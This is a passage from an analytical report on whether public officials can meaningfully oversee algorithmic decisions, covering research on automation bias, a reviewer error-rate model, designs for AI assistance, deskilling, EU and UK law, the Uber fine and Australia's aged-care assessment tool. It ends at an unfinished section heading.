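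Laboratory and field findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because people in laboratories don't always defer to the algorithm either. In one experiment on bail that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing the algorithm's advice. In another, participants who received advice were more accurate than a control group but less accurate than the algorithm, so they must have rejected some good advice. In both kinds of study, people can't tell good advice from bad, so they accept too much or reject too much, depending on the setting.

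A bail judge has a police affidavit, a defence lawyer in the room and years of experience, and usually faces no penalty for rejecting a recommendation. Judges may also have a particular reason to reject recommendations to release people. They told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more if someone they release commits a crime than if they jail someone needlessly. Green cites evidence from several American jurisdictions that judges often override such recommendations.

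Officials are more likely to defer to AI output when they have little other information to check it against. Police officers in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct about three times as often as they were. An officer comparing two blurry faces on a screen has little else to go on. Research on automation bias finds that heavy workloads also make deference more likely. A caseworker who has ninety seconds to review a case and click "confirm" is in a position much closer to the London officers' than to a Virginia judge's, so the evidence from courts shouldn't reassure a benefits office.

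Officials may also be selective about which advice they accept. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands on "selective adherence", which means following advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. Participants did not follow an algorithm more readily than a human expert who gave the same advice, although they may have trusted both too much. In the second experiment, participants followed advice more often when it matched a group stereotype. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the civil servants were on their guard after a recent scandal over an algorithm used against parents who claimed childcare benefits, in which case it is not known how long the effect will last.

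The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether overseers would stop an AI system from discriminating. About 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one programmed to be fair. They followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. The participants were not public officials, but their task was typical of what overseers do. It was also very hard, because someone who sees single cases can hardly notice a pattern that only appears across hundreds.

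Behaviour can also change with practice, and most trials aren't designed to measure this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance, more than half of them in medicine. Only 51 addressed how people's behaviour changes with continued use. Wang and Baiocchi split a tool's overall effect into an immediate effect, when someone first uses it, and a habituation effect, which comes from prior use. Suppose a new tool adds 5 correct decisions per 100 in its first week, but by the sixth month habituation reduces correct decisions by 8 per 100. The overall effect is then a loss of 3, although a one-week trial would have found a gain of 5.

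They also define a "skilling" effect, the difference between someone who used the tool and then lost it and someone who never had it. Measuring it in caseworkers would test Vallor's worry that officials lose the skills they stop practising. The Dane County trial could not measure it because the same judge alternated between cases with and without the PSA. A judge who learned something from the printouts might have applied it to the other cases too, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. Imai and colleagues checked for such carry-over and found none, but acknowledged that their test might have been too weak to detect it.

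### Can people oversee an algorithm at all?

Green compared this kind of evidence with 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents that call for human oversight. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress the official's discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". He concludes that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies ask. An agency can satisfy the first group with a token signature. The second relies on overrides, which in most studies make decisions worse. The third requires officials to understand the algorithm and weigh its output against other factors, but explanations often make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

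Green also finds human oversight contradictory. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it is supposed to predict better than their staff, then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. When the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed risk scores at sentencing, it upheld the sentence under review, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green replies that a score is useless if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, a better safeguard is needed than a judge's discretion. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes people comfortable with systems they would otherwise reject.

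Officials can see facts that an algorithm lacks, such as Marta's pay dates, which explains part of the contradiction. Green would answer that an algorithm that ignores essential facts should be fixed or scrapped. He is right about a problem as common as four-weekly pay, but other facts will be too rare for any designer to foresee.

There is also good evidence against such a general conclusion. The judge in Dane County was better than the PSA, and in Vaccaro and colleagues' review, people who were better than the AI improved on it. The most direct counterexample, which Green himself cites, comes from Allegheny County. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues studied child-protection call screeners there after a technical fault had made the county's risk tool show some wrong scores. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.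 Nobody had told them which scores were wrong, but they had the caller's account to go on.

So some officials can oversee some systems, when they know the work and have information of their own. Green's conclusion that officials cannot do this reliably holds if "reliably" means that an agency can assume its staff can do it without testing them.

### What a reviewer catches and what a reviewer spoils

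Suppose a system decides 1,000 applications for the housing supplement and gets 50 of them wrong. A reviewer checks every decision. She corrects 40 per cent of the errors, which leaves 30, but she also wrongly changes 3 per cent of the 950 correct decisions, which adds 28 or 29 new errors. The city ends up with about 58 wrong decisions, compared with 50 without her review.

Let *e* be the system's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the reviewer catches, and *s* the share of its correct outputs that she spoils. After the review, the error rate is

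*e* × (1 − *c*) + *s* × (1 − *e*).

This is lower than *e* only when

*c* × *e* > *s* × (1 − *e*).

In the example, the reviewer corrects errors in 2 per cent of all outputs but spoils 2.85 per cent that were correct. For the review to remove more errors than it adds, if everything else stays the same, the reviewer would have to catch more than 57 per cent of the errors, or spoil no more than about 2.1 per cent of the correct outputs.

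The same reviewer can help a great deal when the system is less accurate. She reduces errors whenever the system is wrong in more than *s* / (*s* + *c*) of cases, or about 7 per cent for her.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 before review | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 144 |
| 5% | 50 | about 58 |
| 1% | 10 | about 36 |

The more accurate a system is, the better its reviewer must be at telling wrong outputs from correct ones if her changes are to fix more errors than they introduce. If the system is wrong in 5 per cent of cases, she must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong output as a correct one, and if it is wrong in 1 per cent, more than 99 times as likely.

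Her override rate would not reveal the problem. She changes 48 or 49 outputs in 1,000 and the system makes 50 errors, so a manager who saw only those two figures might think she was doing an excellent job. But fewer than half of her changes are right. A colleague who confirms every output has an override rate of zero and leaves the city with 50 errors, fewer than she does.

The calculation treats all errors as equally bad, but a council may disagree. Suppose the 1,000 outputs are all refusals, and 50 of those tenants were entitled to the money. The only new mistake the reviewer can make is to pay someone who doesn't qualify. She corrects 20 wrongful refusals but makes 28 or 29 wrongful payments. That is worth doing if the council considers a wrongful refusal at least one and a half times as bad as a wrongful payment. Marta's council decided that wrongful refusals were worse when it set the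 system's goals.

The city could also give her fewer files. Suppose 30 of the 50 errors are among 100 tenants with irregular pay dates, and she reviews only those. If she is as accurate as before, she catches 12 errors and wrongly changes about 2 correct outputs, which leaves the city with about 40 errors. She would also have ten times as long to spend on each file.

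## Designing AI assistance that improves an official's judgement

Once a city has decided which files its caseworkers will review, it has to decide what the screen shows them. It can show a verdict, a probability, arguments on both sides, a summary of the file, or nothing until the caseworker has made up her own mind. This choice affects how people decide, though a supplier may treat it as a question of layout.

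### What would count as an improvement

A tool has improved a caseworker's judgement if she makes better decisions with it, knows when she might be wrong, and can still do the job when the tool is down.

Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether she decides better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment in which people solved puzzles with help from an AI that was right 60 per cent of the time. Someone who copied every answer would score 60 per cent, the same as someone who ignored the AI and solved 60 per cent alone. The paper separately counts how often people agree with correct AI answers and how often they recover from incorrect ones. The city could run this test on closed files, where it already knows the right answers and mistakes won't harm tenants.

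Tests of AI assistance should measure officials' confidence separately, because AI advice seems to remove people's doubts even when those doubts are justified. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants without advice chose "I don't know" about 35 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the figure fell to 1 per cent, and paying participants for correct answers raised it only to 7 per cent. A caseworker who feels no doubt may not ask for further evidence, such as a payslip.

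The city also can't rely on asking its staff whether the tool has made them better. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who played a board game with AI help finished with about 27 of the 64 discs, compared with 22 for people without it. They had no reliable advantage in later rounds without the AI, but still rated their own success more highly. A better check is to ask caseworkers how sure they are of each answer and compare their confidence with how often they are right.

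Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial to measure what staff can do without the tool. Some people would always have it, some would never have it, and the rest would gain or lose access on staggered dates.

### The caseworker's own view first

One common design requires officials to record their own answer before they see the system's output. *Show me the evidence* (2026) calls this "cognitive forcing". The design gives the city a record of every change of mind, so the city can count how often the system's advice corrected a wrong answer and how often it replaced a right answer with a wrong one.

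Recording a view first doesn't stop the advice from pulling people towards it. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The pull of the advice can be expressed as

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate).

An expert who first estimates 20 per cent, sees advice of 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.51, so the experts moved about halfway towards the advice. Moving halfway can be sensible when the adviser is as good as the expert, since averaging two independent estimates tends to reduce error. But the experts also moved when the advice was worse than their own estimate, and the advice seemed to influence them more under time pressure. A box for recording her own answer will probably do little for a caseworker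 who has ninety seconds per file unless she also gets more time.

### Arguments instead of a verdict

*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (Yin, Miller and colleagues, 2026) describes systems that present competing hypotheses with the evidence for and against each, without recommending one. In Marta's case, the screen would show "over the limit: €2,000 received this month" beside "under the limit: two pay dates 28 days apart, average €1,083". The caseworker would then have to work out which figure the by-law means. Most files contain no real doubt, however, and listing arguments for and against in every one would waste time and might make weak objections look serious.

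*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) compared this design with others. Its 290 British participants judged whether a theme was present. They did this with no AI, with a recommendation alone, with a recommendation and an explanation, with a recommendation and a way to explore alternatives, or with evidence alone. Equal performance can hide a difference in bias, so the experiment measured how well participants distinguished cases where the theme was present from cases where it was absent, and separately measured how readily they answered "present".

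An invented example shows why a benefits office should do the same. Anna and Ben each decide the claims of 100 entitled and 100 unentitled tenants. Anna wrongly refuses 10 entitled tenants and wrongly pays 30 others. Ben wrongly refuses 30 and wrongly pays 10. Both are right 80 per cent of the time. Let *H* be the share of unentitled tenants they refuse, *F* the share of entitled tenants they refuse, and *Z* the function that converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Then

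sensitivity *d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*), and criterion *c* = −½ [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)].

Anna and Ben both have a sensitivity of about 1.8, so they are equally good at telling entitled tenants from those who aren't. Anna's criterion is +0.38 and Ben's is −0.38, so Ben refuses more readily. If a new screen made caseworkers like Anna decide like Ben, accuracy would stay the same, but 20 more entitled tenants would go without their money.

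### Advice on some files only

A city can also switch the advice off where its staff do better alone. Suppose 900 tenants have regular pay and 100 have irregular pay. The model is right on 98 per cent of the regular files and 60 per cent of the irregular ones, while caseworkers alone are right on 95 and 85 per cent. If caseworkers always follow the advice, they make 58 mistakes when they get it on every file, 60 when they get none, and 33 when they get it only on the regular files.

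The calculation assumes that caseworkers treat the remaining files as they would have without the system. But they might take a lack of advice to mean that nothing is wrong, or trust the tool's advice on other files more because it seems to give advice only when it is reliable. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) describes a way to test such reactions. Participants answer a question and rate their confidence, then see either AI advice or the message "No advice available", and may change their answer.

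### Two scores for the same applicant

Two equally good models might give the same person different scores, such as 7 and 5 out of 10, yet either score can look like a fact about her when seen alone. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, tested whether this matters at a selective American university. They trained two models to predict admission on slightly different sets of past applications. The models were about equally accurate overall, but gave different scores to 73 per cent of the 19,545 applicants in the 2022 cycle. For each applicant, chance determined which model's score the admissions officers saw.

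The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher score raised their admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The difference did not grow consistently when the models' scores were further apart. An arbitrary choice between two models therefore seems to have had little influence on who got in.

The result is less reassuring than it sounds. The margin of error runs from a loss of about 0.2 percentage points to a gain of about 1.1. Only about 4 per cent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score, so a gain of one point would raise an applicant's chances by a quarter. Lee and colleagues also can't tell whether the officers discounted the score sensibly or hardly used it. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, and officers also had essays and recommendation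 letters to read. A caseworker who sees little besides a score might rely on it much more.

The experiment also did not test the effect of showing officials the uncertainty, because each officer saw a single score with no range. A public body could test this by showing some staff a range, such as "between 5 and 7", or both models' scores, and comparing their decisions with those of staff who see one number. It could also randomise as the experiment did, since nobody receives a score from a model known to be worse.

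### Explaining the system's bias

Most explanations give an official the reasons for the system's output, and they often make people trust wrong advice more. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) instead tested a chart presented as showing how biased the AI was. In the study, 48 American non-experts decided whether to grant parole to candidates whose profiles came from COMPAS data, adjusted to remove any link between reoffending and race or sex. Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation and some with both a recommendation and a chart. The recommendations were simulated and right half the time, and the charts showed random numbers.

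| | Alone | With AI advice | With advice and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Correct decisions | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Average gap in accuracy between black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Gap expected from chance alone | about 27 points | about 19 points | about 14 points |
| Usability score out of 100 | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer, but the row on chance, which is not in their paper, suggests another explanation. They measured the size of each person's gap and ignored its direction, so even an unbiased person would usually have a gap above zero. If someone judges four black and four white candidates, a single mistake changes the gap by 25 points. With more cases, these chance differences average out. People with no racial bias who are right 60 per cent of the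 time would be expected to show gaps of about the size observed. The researchers found in a simulation beforehand that the unequal numbers of cases made no significant difference, but that is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The share of parole refusals that were correct also rose, from 45 per cent when people decided alone to 63 per cent with the charts. But more than half of people's refusals taken together must have been correct, because half the candidates had reoffended and people were right 60 per cent of the time. The 45 per cent is probably an average across people who each refused parole only a few times.

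The experiment therefore can't settle whether such charts help, though a repeat with the same number of cases in each condition could. The chart's drawbacks are clearer. Participants found the screen with the chart harder to use, and they were right only 60 per cent of the time about which group the supposed bias harmed.

### Summaries and drafts

A language model that summarises a file can influence an official's decision without recommending anything, because it selects the facts the official reads first. In *First Impressions* (2026), people read product reviews and an AI summary. The summary influenced their opinions more when they read it before the reviews than after, whereas the reviews had the same influence in either position. Caseworkers may respond differently from shoppers, but the result is a reason to show officials the original documents before the summary.

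Having an official read all eighty pages of a file would remove much of the time saving, since she would hardly need a summary afterwards. A compromise is to have her read the application and the payslips herself, then give her a summary of the rest, with a link from each statement to the page it came from. The links help only if she opens some of them, and they can't reveal a fact that the summary left out.

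For *Fault Lines* (2026), Lyu, Taghiyeva and colleagues interviewed 17 people who work on or with AI in British public services. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment. The summary "called out something completely different", and the interviewee thought the person being assessed might not have received the right care plan if the social worker had not read it. This is one second-hand story, so it can't show how often such mistakes happen, but a manager who received only the summary would have had nothing to compare it with.

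Drafts may also be too alike. Another interviewee, discussing support plans for children with special educational needs, said parents feared that "all the plans will start looking the same." A fluent, accurate draft can still omit what distinguishes one child from another.

*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes how an office in Brazil used a language model for legal questions while keeping the facts of each case out of it. The office handles disciplinary cases for the Federal District's health department. Staff asked the model, which had the relevant laws loaded, a legal question without names or case numbers, and it returned an outline of the legal grounds. The official then added the facts outside the tool, and both the official and the head of the unit checked the document before issuing it. In a second unit, which audits contracts and spending,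 three people checked every AI-assisted draft.

Average processing time fell from 17.9 to 14.7 days in the disciplinary office and from 34 to 17 days in the audit unit. The audit unit's technical reports also rose from 66 to 122. However, Gomes devised the method, taught it and managed both units, and his arrival coincided with its introduction. The disciplinary office also handled fewer cases in the second year (1,581, down from 1,752). Nobody measured whether the decisions were better. The results suggest that offices can check every draft and still get faster.

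Keeping the facts of a case out of the tool protects privacy and means the official has to look at them, but the outline can still influence which facts seem relevant. An official who asks about unauthorised absence will get the law on absence, and may not notice that the case is really about illness.

### What people can still do alone

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. Some participants could get answers from GPT-5 until the researchers removed it without warning. Everyone then tried three problems alone and could skip any of them without penalty.

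| | Solved: after AI help | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: after AI help | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the harm. It excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, but weak participants with AI help could pass that test by copying answers. The second experiment screened people with a test they took without AI. The difference in problems solved then shrank to 6 points, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance.

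How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second experiment, those who mostly asked for answers later solved 65 per cent of the problems, compared with 76 per cent for those who asked for hints. Participants chose how to use it, so the difference may partly reflect existing differences between the two groups. The sessions lasted only about 15 minutes, participants earned nothing for correct answers, and Liu and colleagues tested them immediately afterwards. Nobody can tell from this whether a caseworker would lose her skills over a year. If she did become less persistent, though, she might close a puzzling file instead of phoning the employer.

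Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, looked for a way to reduce deskilling while keeping the AI available. Their 704 participants also practised fractions. Some received feedback between exercises on how much help they had requested and what that meant for their learning. The feedback cut the odds of requesting a full answer by about half and, in a later test without AI, raised the odds of a correct answer by about half. Someone who would have got 60 per cent right without the feedback would get about 69 per cent right with it. A scheme that awarded more points for working with less help had no detectable effect.

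The best-known evidence from real work comes from colonoscopy, where software marks possible growths on the screen. In Poland, 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4 per cent of those afterwards. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the study compared two three-month periods without randomisation, so other changes could explain the fall. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that the patients differed between the periods and that detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

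A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after they used AI. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before using AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. The margin of error allows a fall to about 23 per cent, so the trial doesn't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one. Less experienced doctors found more polyps while using AI, but that gain did not clearly last after they stopped.

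A public body shouldn't assume that AI assistance will either build or erode its staff's skills. It could train new caseworkers on files without the tool, set the assistant to offer hints before answers, and have all caseworkers decide closed files unaided a few times a year. It shouldn't judge trainees by their assisted work. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, found that people did better with AI than they did later without it.

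### Drafting a group's agreement

Some public decisions need the judgement of a group, such as a citizens' panel on the fraud threshold. A Google DeepMind team led by Michael Henry Tessler built a system to help groups find common ground, and named it the "Habermas Machine" after the political theorist Jürgen Habermas. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) explains how it works:

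1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question.
2. A language model drafts many candidate group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model predicts how each participant would rank them, and the system combines the predictions in a simulated election.
4. Participants rank the leading statements themselves and write criticisms of the winner.
5. The system uses the criticisms to draft revised statements, and the participants choose again.

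In experiments with 5,734 UK residents in 2023, participants preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators about 56 per cent of the time, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that participants also rated the system's statements as clearer and fairer, and that their views moved closer together than in unmediated discussions. The revised statements included minority criticisms.

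A preference of 56 per cent is a modest lead, and agreement on a statement doesn't make it true or fair to people outside the group. Agreement may not settle the question either, because a panel could unanimously endorse "the city should fight fraud without burdening honest claimants" while half its members would accept 13 wrongful flags for each additional fraud caught and the other half would accept only one. The city should have members vote on the number as well as the wording, and publish the minority's objections in the minority's own words.

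Critics also object to consensus as the goal. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, Volpe points out that Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Palomo Hernández adds that choosing what to optimise and how to combine rankings already assumes a view of what deliberation is for. A different rule for combining the same rankings could produce a different winner.

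Getting people to take part is also a practical problem. A study of 1,850 Germans found them less willing to join deliberation that AI facilitated, especially if they were sceptical of AI. They had not seen any actual output, and might have changed their minds if they had. But if sceptics stay away, a panel will reach agreement more easily because the people most likely to object are missing. *Habermolt* (2026) notes that participants must also still find time to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, even if AI makes the mediation faster.

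### Whether a machine can be a wise adviser

Johnson and colleagues consider metacognition central to building wise machines. Besides calculating Marta's income, an adviser with this ability would notice that one month looks different from the others, recognise that it can't tell why, and ask for the pay dates. It would also point out that the by-law doesn't define "monthly income".

An agency can test part of this by giving the system closed case files with a document missing and counting how often it requests the right one. The agency can also compare how often the system expresses doubt when its answer is wrong with how often it does so when its answer is right. A system that passes would be a better adviser than one that always returns a confident verdict, whatever one thinks about its inner workings.

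A sceptic can accept such results and still deny that the system is wise. Aristotle's clever man also knows what he doesn't know, and uses this to get what he wants. The supplier who tuned the city's queue to recover money could have recovered more with a model that was very good at detecting its own limits. Johnson and colleagues can answer that their account of wisdom also has a moral part. But Marta's interests conflict with the taxpayers', and even if the designers think their system balances them well, the council never chose that balance.

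The sceptic's objection justifies limiting the AI adviser's role, but not rejecting its help. The city can use the adviser to identify missing facts and unusual cases, while the council sets the priorities and an official decides the questions the by-law leaves open.

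## Building human review that can change the outcome

A careful AI adviser is of little use if an official who disagrees with it can't change the result. The caseworker who pressed "confirm" on Marta's refusal had the formal power to pay her, but he had only ninety seconds to review the case and didn't have the pay dates. Courts and regulators have had to work out whether someone in that position has made a decision at all, and their answers suggest what a reviewer needs.

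### When a signature counts as a decision

In Europe the main rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them about as seriously. The article covers software that applies written rules as well as models that learn from data. It allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, the person explicitly consents, or a law authorises them and lays down suitable safeguards. Public bodies usually need a law, because a tenant who depends on the money can hardly refuse consent.

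Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision, so an agency may be tempted to hire somebody just to approve the system's output. In joint guidelines finalised in 2018, European data protection authorities said that human involvement has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

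In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union rejected a version of another argument an agency might make, that the software only supplied a number and somebody else decided. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman's chance of repaying a loan, and a bank then turned her down. The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise she would have been unable to get an explanation, because the bank couldn't explain the score and SCHUFA said it had made no decision.

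The ruling matters to a city that buys fraud scores from a supplier, because a court may treat the score as the decision if the city's investigators stop payments to almost everyone with a high score. The Court gave no percentage, and the rate of agreement would be a poor test, since the judge in Dane County agreed with the risk tool in 70 per cent of cases without seeing its advice. If caseworkers confirm 97 per cent of outputs, the system may be excellent or the caseworkers may not be reading the files. The city can show which is true only if it records what the caseworkers looked at.

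The United Kingdom has loosened its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, an organisation may generally make significant decisions by software alone if it tells people, lets them make their case and contest the result, and provides human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify by regulation what that means. In its AI guidance, the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, expects reviewers to weigh and interpret the system's recommendation, consider factors beyond it, and be able to go against it.

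Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires suppliers to build high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the public body using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. The European Commission's proposed postponement also covers these duties, which would start by 2 December 2027 at the latest for uses on the high-risk list. A supplier can satisfy Article 14 by providing an override that works, but the public body determines whether overseers have time to use it.

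### The Uber fine

The largest fine so far for automated decisions went to a private company, but Article 22 also binds public bodies. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 following a complaint from drivers. The Dutch authority led the case because Uber has its main establishment in the Netherlands, according to *Automated decisions*, a statement by the French regulator CNIL. CNIL worked with the Dutch authority throughout the case.

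PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that Uber's systems tracked driving behaviour and customer ratings between 2018 and 2022. Suspected fraud led to an automatic temporary block on the driver's account, and persistently low ratings led to permanent removal. Both stopped the driver's income from Uber. The Dutch Data Protection Authority also found that Uber had not adequately informed drivers about the automated decisions. Ravia and Hammer (2026) report in *Dutch Data Protection Authority Fines Uber €825 Million for Fully Automated Deactivation* that Uber has since ended the violations.

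The temporary blocks counted as violations, as did the permanent ones. A benefits office that automatically stops a payment and has an official review the case a week later could face the same objection, because the recipient's rent may be due before the review.

Sterling reports in *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that Uber will appeal and says its policies include human reviews. But a policy doesn't show that anyone looked at a particular driver's case before Uber closed the account. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a similar defence from Uber in a case about drivers the company had dismissed for alleged fraud. The court was not convinced that staff had played much more than a symbolic part, partly because Uber had not shown what qualifications and knowledge they had.

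### Five conditions for a reviewer

The legal tests name authority, competence and access to the relevant data. A reviewer who has these can still fail for lack of time or for fear of her manager, so a public body should make sure of five things:

1. The reviewer can replace the outcome herself, and the software will carry out her decision.
2. She knows the law, understands this kind of case and has learned where the system tends to go wrong.
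3. She has enough time to read the evidence.
4. She can see evidence that did not come from the system, and can ask for more.
5. Disagreeing with the system does not harm her pay, her prospects or her workload.

Failing any one of these conditions can make the review worthless. The Australian officials who dealt with missed job-search appointments knew the cases, but the software cancelled payments without giving them a chance to consider whether cancellation was right. Competence can disappear more slowly, for example when a housing office replaces its experienced caseworkers with recruits who have only seen the system's proposals.

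A review can easily appear to meet the fourth condition without meeting it. Suppose a reviewer doubts the €2,000 that the system shows as Marta's pay for the month and looks it up in the payroll data. She finds the same figure, because the system took it from there, and concludes that the system was right. To check it properly, she needs to see the payslips or phone Marta.

Poland's job centres show what can happen when officials have authority but several of the other conditions are missing. From 2014 they used a scored questionnaire to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group that studied the scheme, linked this to lack of time, fear of supervisors' reactions and a belief that the computer was objective.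 Poland later abandoned the profiling.

### Two minutes and twenty-four seconds

A public body can check the time condition with simple arithmetic before it hires anyone. Suppose a system produces 1,200 decisions a day, and six reviewers check them all, each working 480 minutes. The time for each case is

6 × 480 / 1,200 = 2.4 minutes.

That assumes reviewers spend their whole working day reviewing. If breaks, meetings and training take up 90 minutes of each reviewer's day, the time for each review falls to just under 2 minutes.

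If it takes 12 minutes to read an application, compare it with the payslips and check the by-law, six reviewers can properly review 240 of the day's 1,200 cases. Checking every case would take 30 reviewers. A city that can't afford them should review fewer decisions instead of reviewing all of them badly. For example, if 300 of the outputs are refusals and the city lets approvals through automatically, the reviewers have 9.6 minutes for each refusal. Some overpayments will then go unnoticed, but Marta's council has already decided that refusing an entitled tenant is the worse mistake.

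A reviewer who disagrees with the system also has less than the average time for her other files. Each of the six reviewers has 200 files a day. If one of them overrides ten outputs and spends 12 minutes on each, she has used two hours and has 1.9 minutes for each of the other 190 files. She must either rush those or finish fewer than a colleague who confirms everything. An office that judges staff by closed files therefore penalises disagreement, even if no manager meant to.

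### Australia's aged-care assessments

In Australia, assessors in the national system for assessing older people lost the first condition entirely. When an older person wants government-funded care, an assessor enters their answers into software called the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). An algorithm then sets the person's funding classification. For Support at Home, the programme for people who want to keep living in their own homes, a second algorithm determines how urgently they need help. The national audit office (ANAO) describes the classification algorithm as rules-based in *Aged care single assessment system*. HelloCare (2025), a news site for the care sector, reported that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing insists the tool is not AI.

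HelloCare found that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's May 2025 guide still let assessors accept or adjust the tool's results, and that the software had override buttons. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate committee heard that the government had already decided to end this in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget, and that the change took effect on 1 November 2025. Emails in the department's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026) show staff circulating "Dot points on override" 18 days before the change. Since then the system alone has determined the classification, which makes it an automated decision even though a trained person conducts every assessment.

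Formally, people still exercise the legal power. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *My Aged Care assessor portal user guide 12* (2026) states that assessment delegates hold powers as the System Governor, the office that runs the scheme under the Aged Care Act 2024. But another departmental guide tells assessors that they can't override the classification. Scarr (2026), an opposition senator on the committee that scrutinises such rules, pointed out in *Senate Speech* in March that the rule cited in that guide doesn't mention overriding. He said that nothing put before the committee had suggested a ban on overriding.

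The Commonwealth Ombudsman later concluded that current law gives assessors no authority to replace the system's decisions. That is compatible with what Scarr found, because officials have only the powers the law gives them, and a rule that doesn't mention overrides doesn't give them the power to override. The committee could easily have read the rules without noticing the omission. Another senator, David Pocock, asked the department what the point of the assessors was. According to The Medical Republic, the inquiry heard that they were there to run the algorithm.

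#### The case for consistency

The department defends standard assessments on the grounds that money for aged care is limited and that they share it out consistently and fairly. This is a serious argument, because if the budget is fixed, an assessor who gives one man a higher classification out of sympathy takes care from somebody else, who may have a stricter assessor. The department has contracted many organisations to carry out assessments, so some variation between assessors seems likely. An assessor also never meets the person who waits longer because of her decision. About 113,150 people were already waiting for an assessment in October 2025, according to ANAO.

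However, people who give the same answers may have different needs, as Marta's pay showed. The department could also limit variation in other ways, such as checking overrides for patterns. Its argument supports restricting overrides but doesn't show that they should be banned.

Some evidence suggests the tool misses some people's needs. Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had more than 150 examples of incorrect outcomes, according to Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026). Providers earn more when their clients receive more funding, so they have an interest in finding such examples. The Inspector-General of Aged Care has no such interest, and its *Submission to the Support at Home program Senate inquiry* (2026) lists flaws in the IAT, long waits, co-payments and rising prices among the features of the programme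 that too often speed up older people's decline. Neither source shows how common wrong classifications are.

#### Whether anyone tested it

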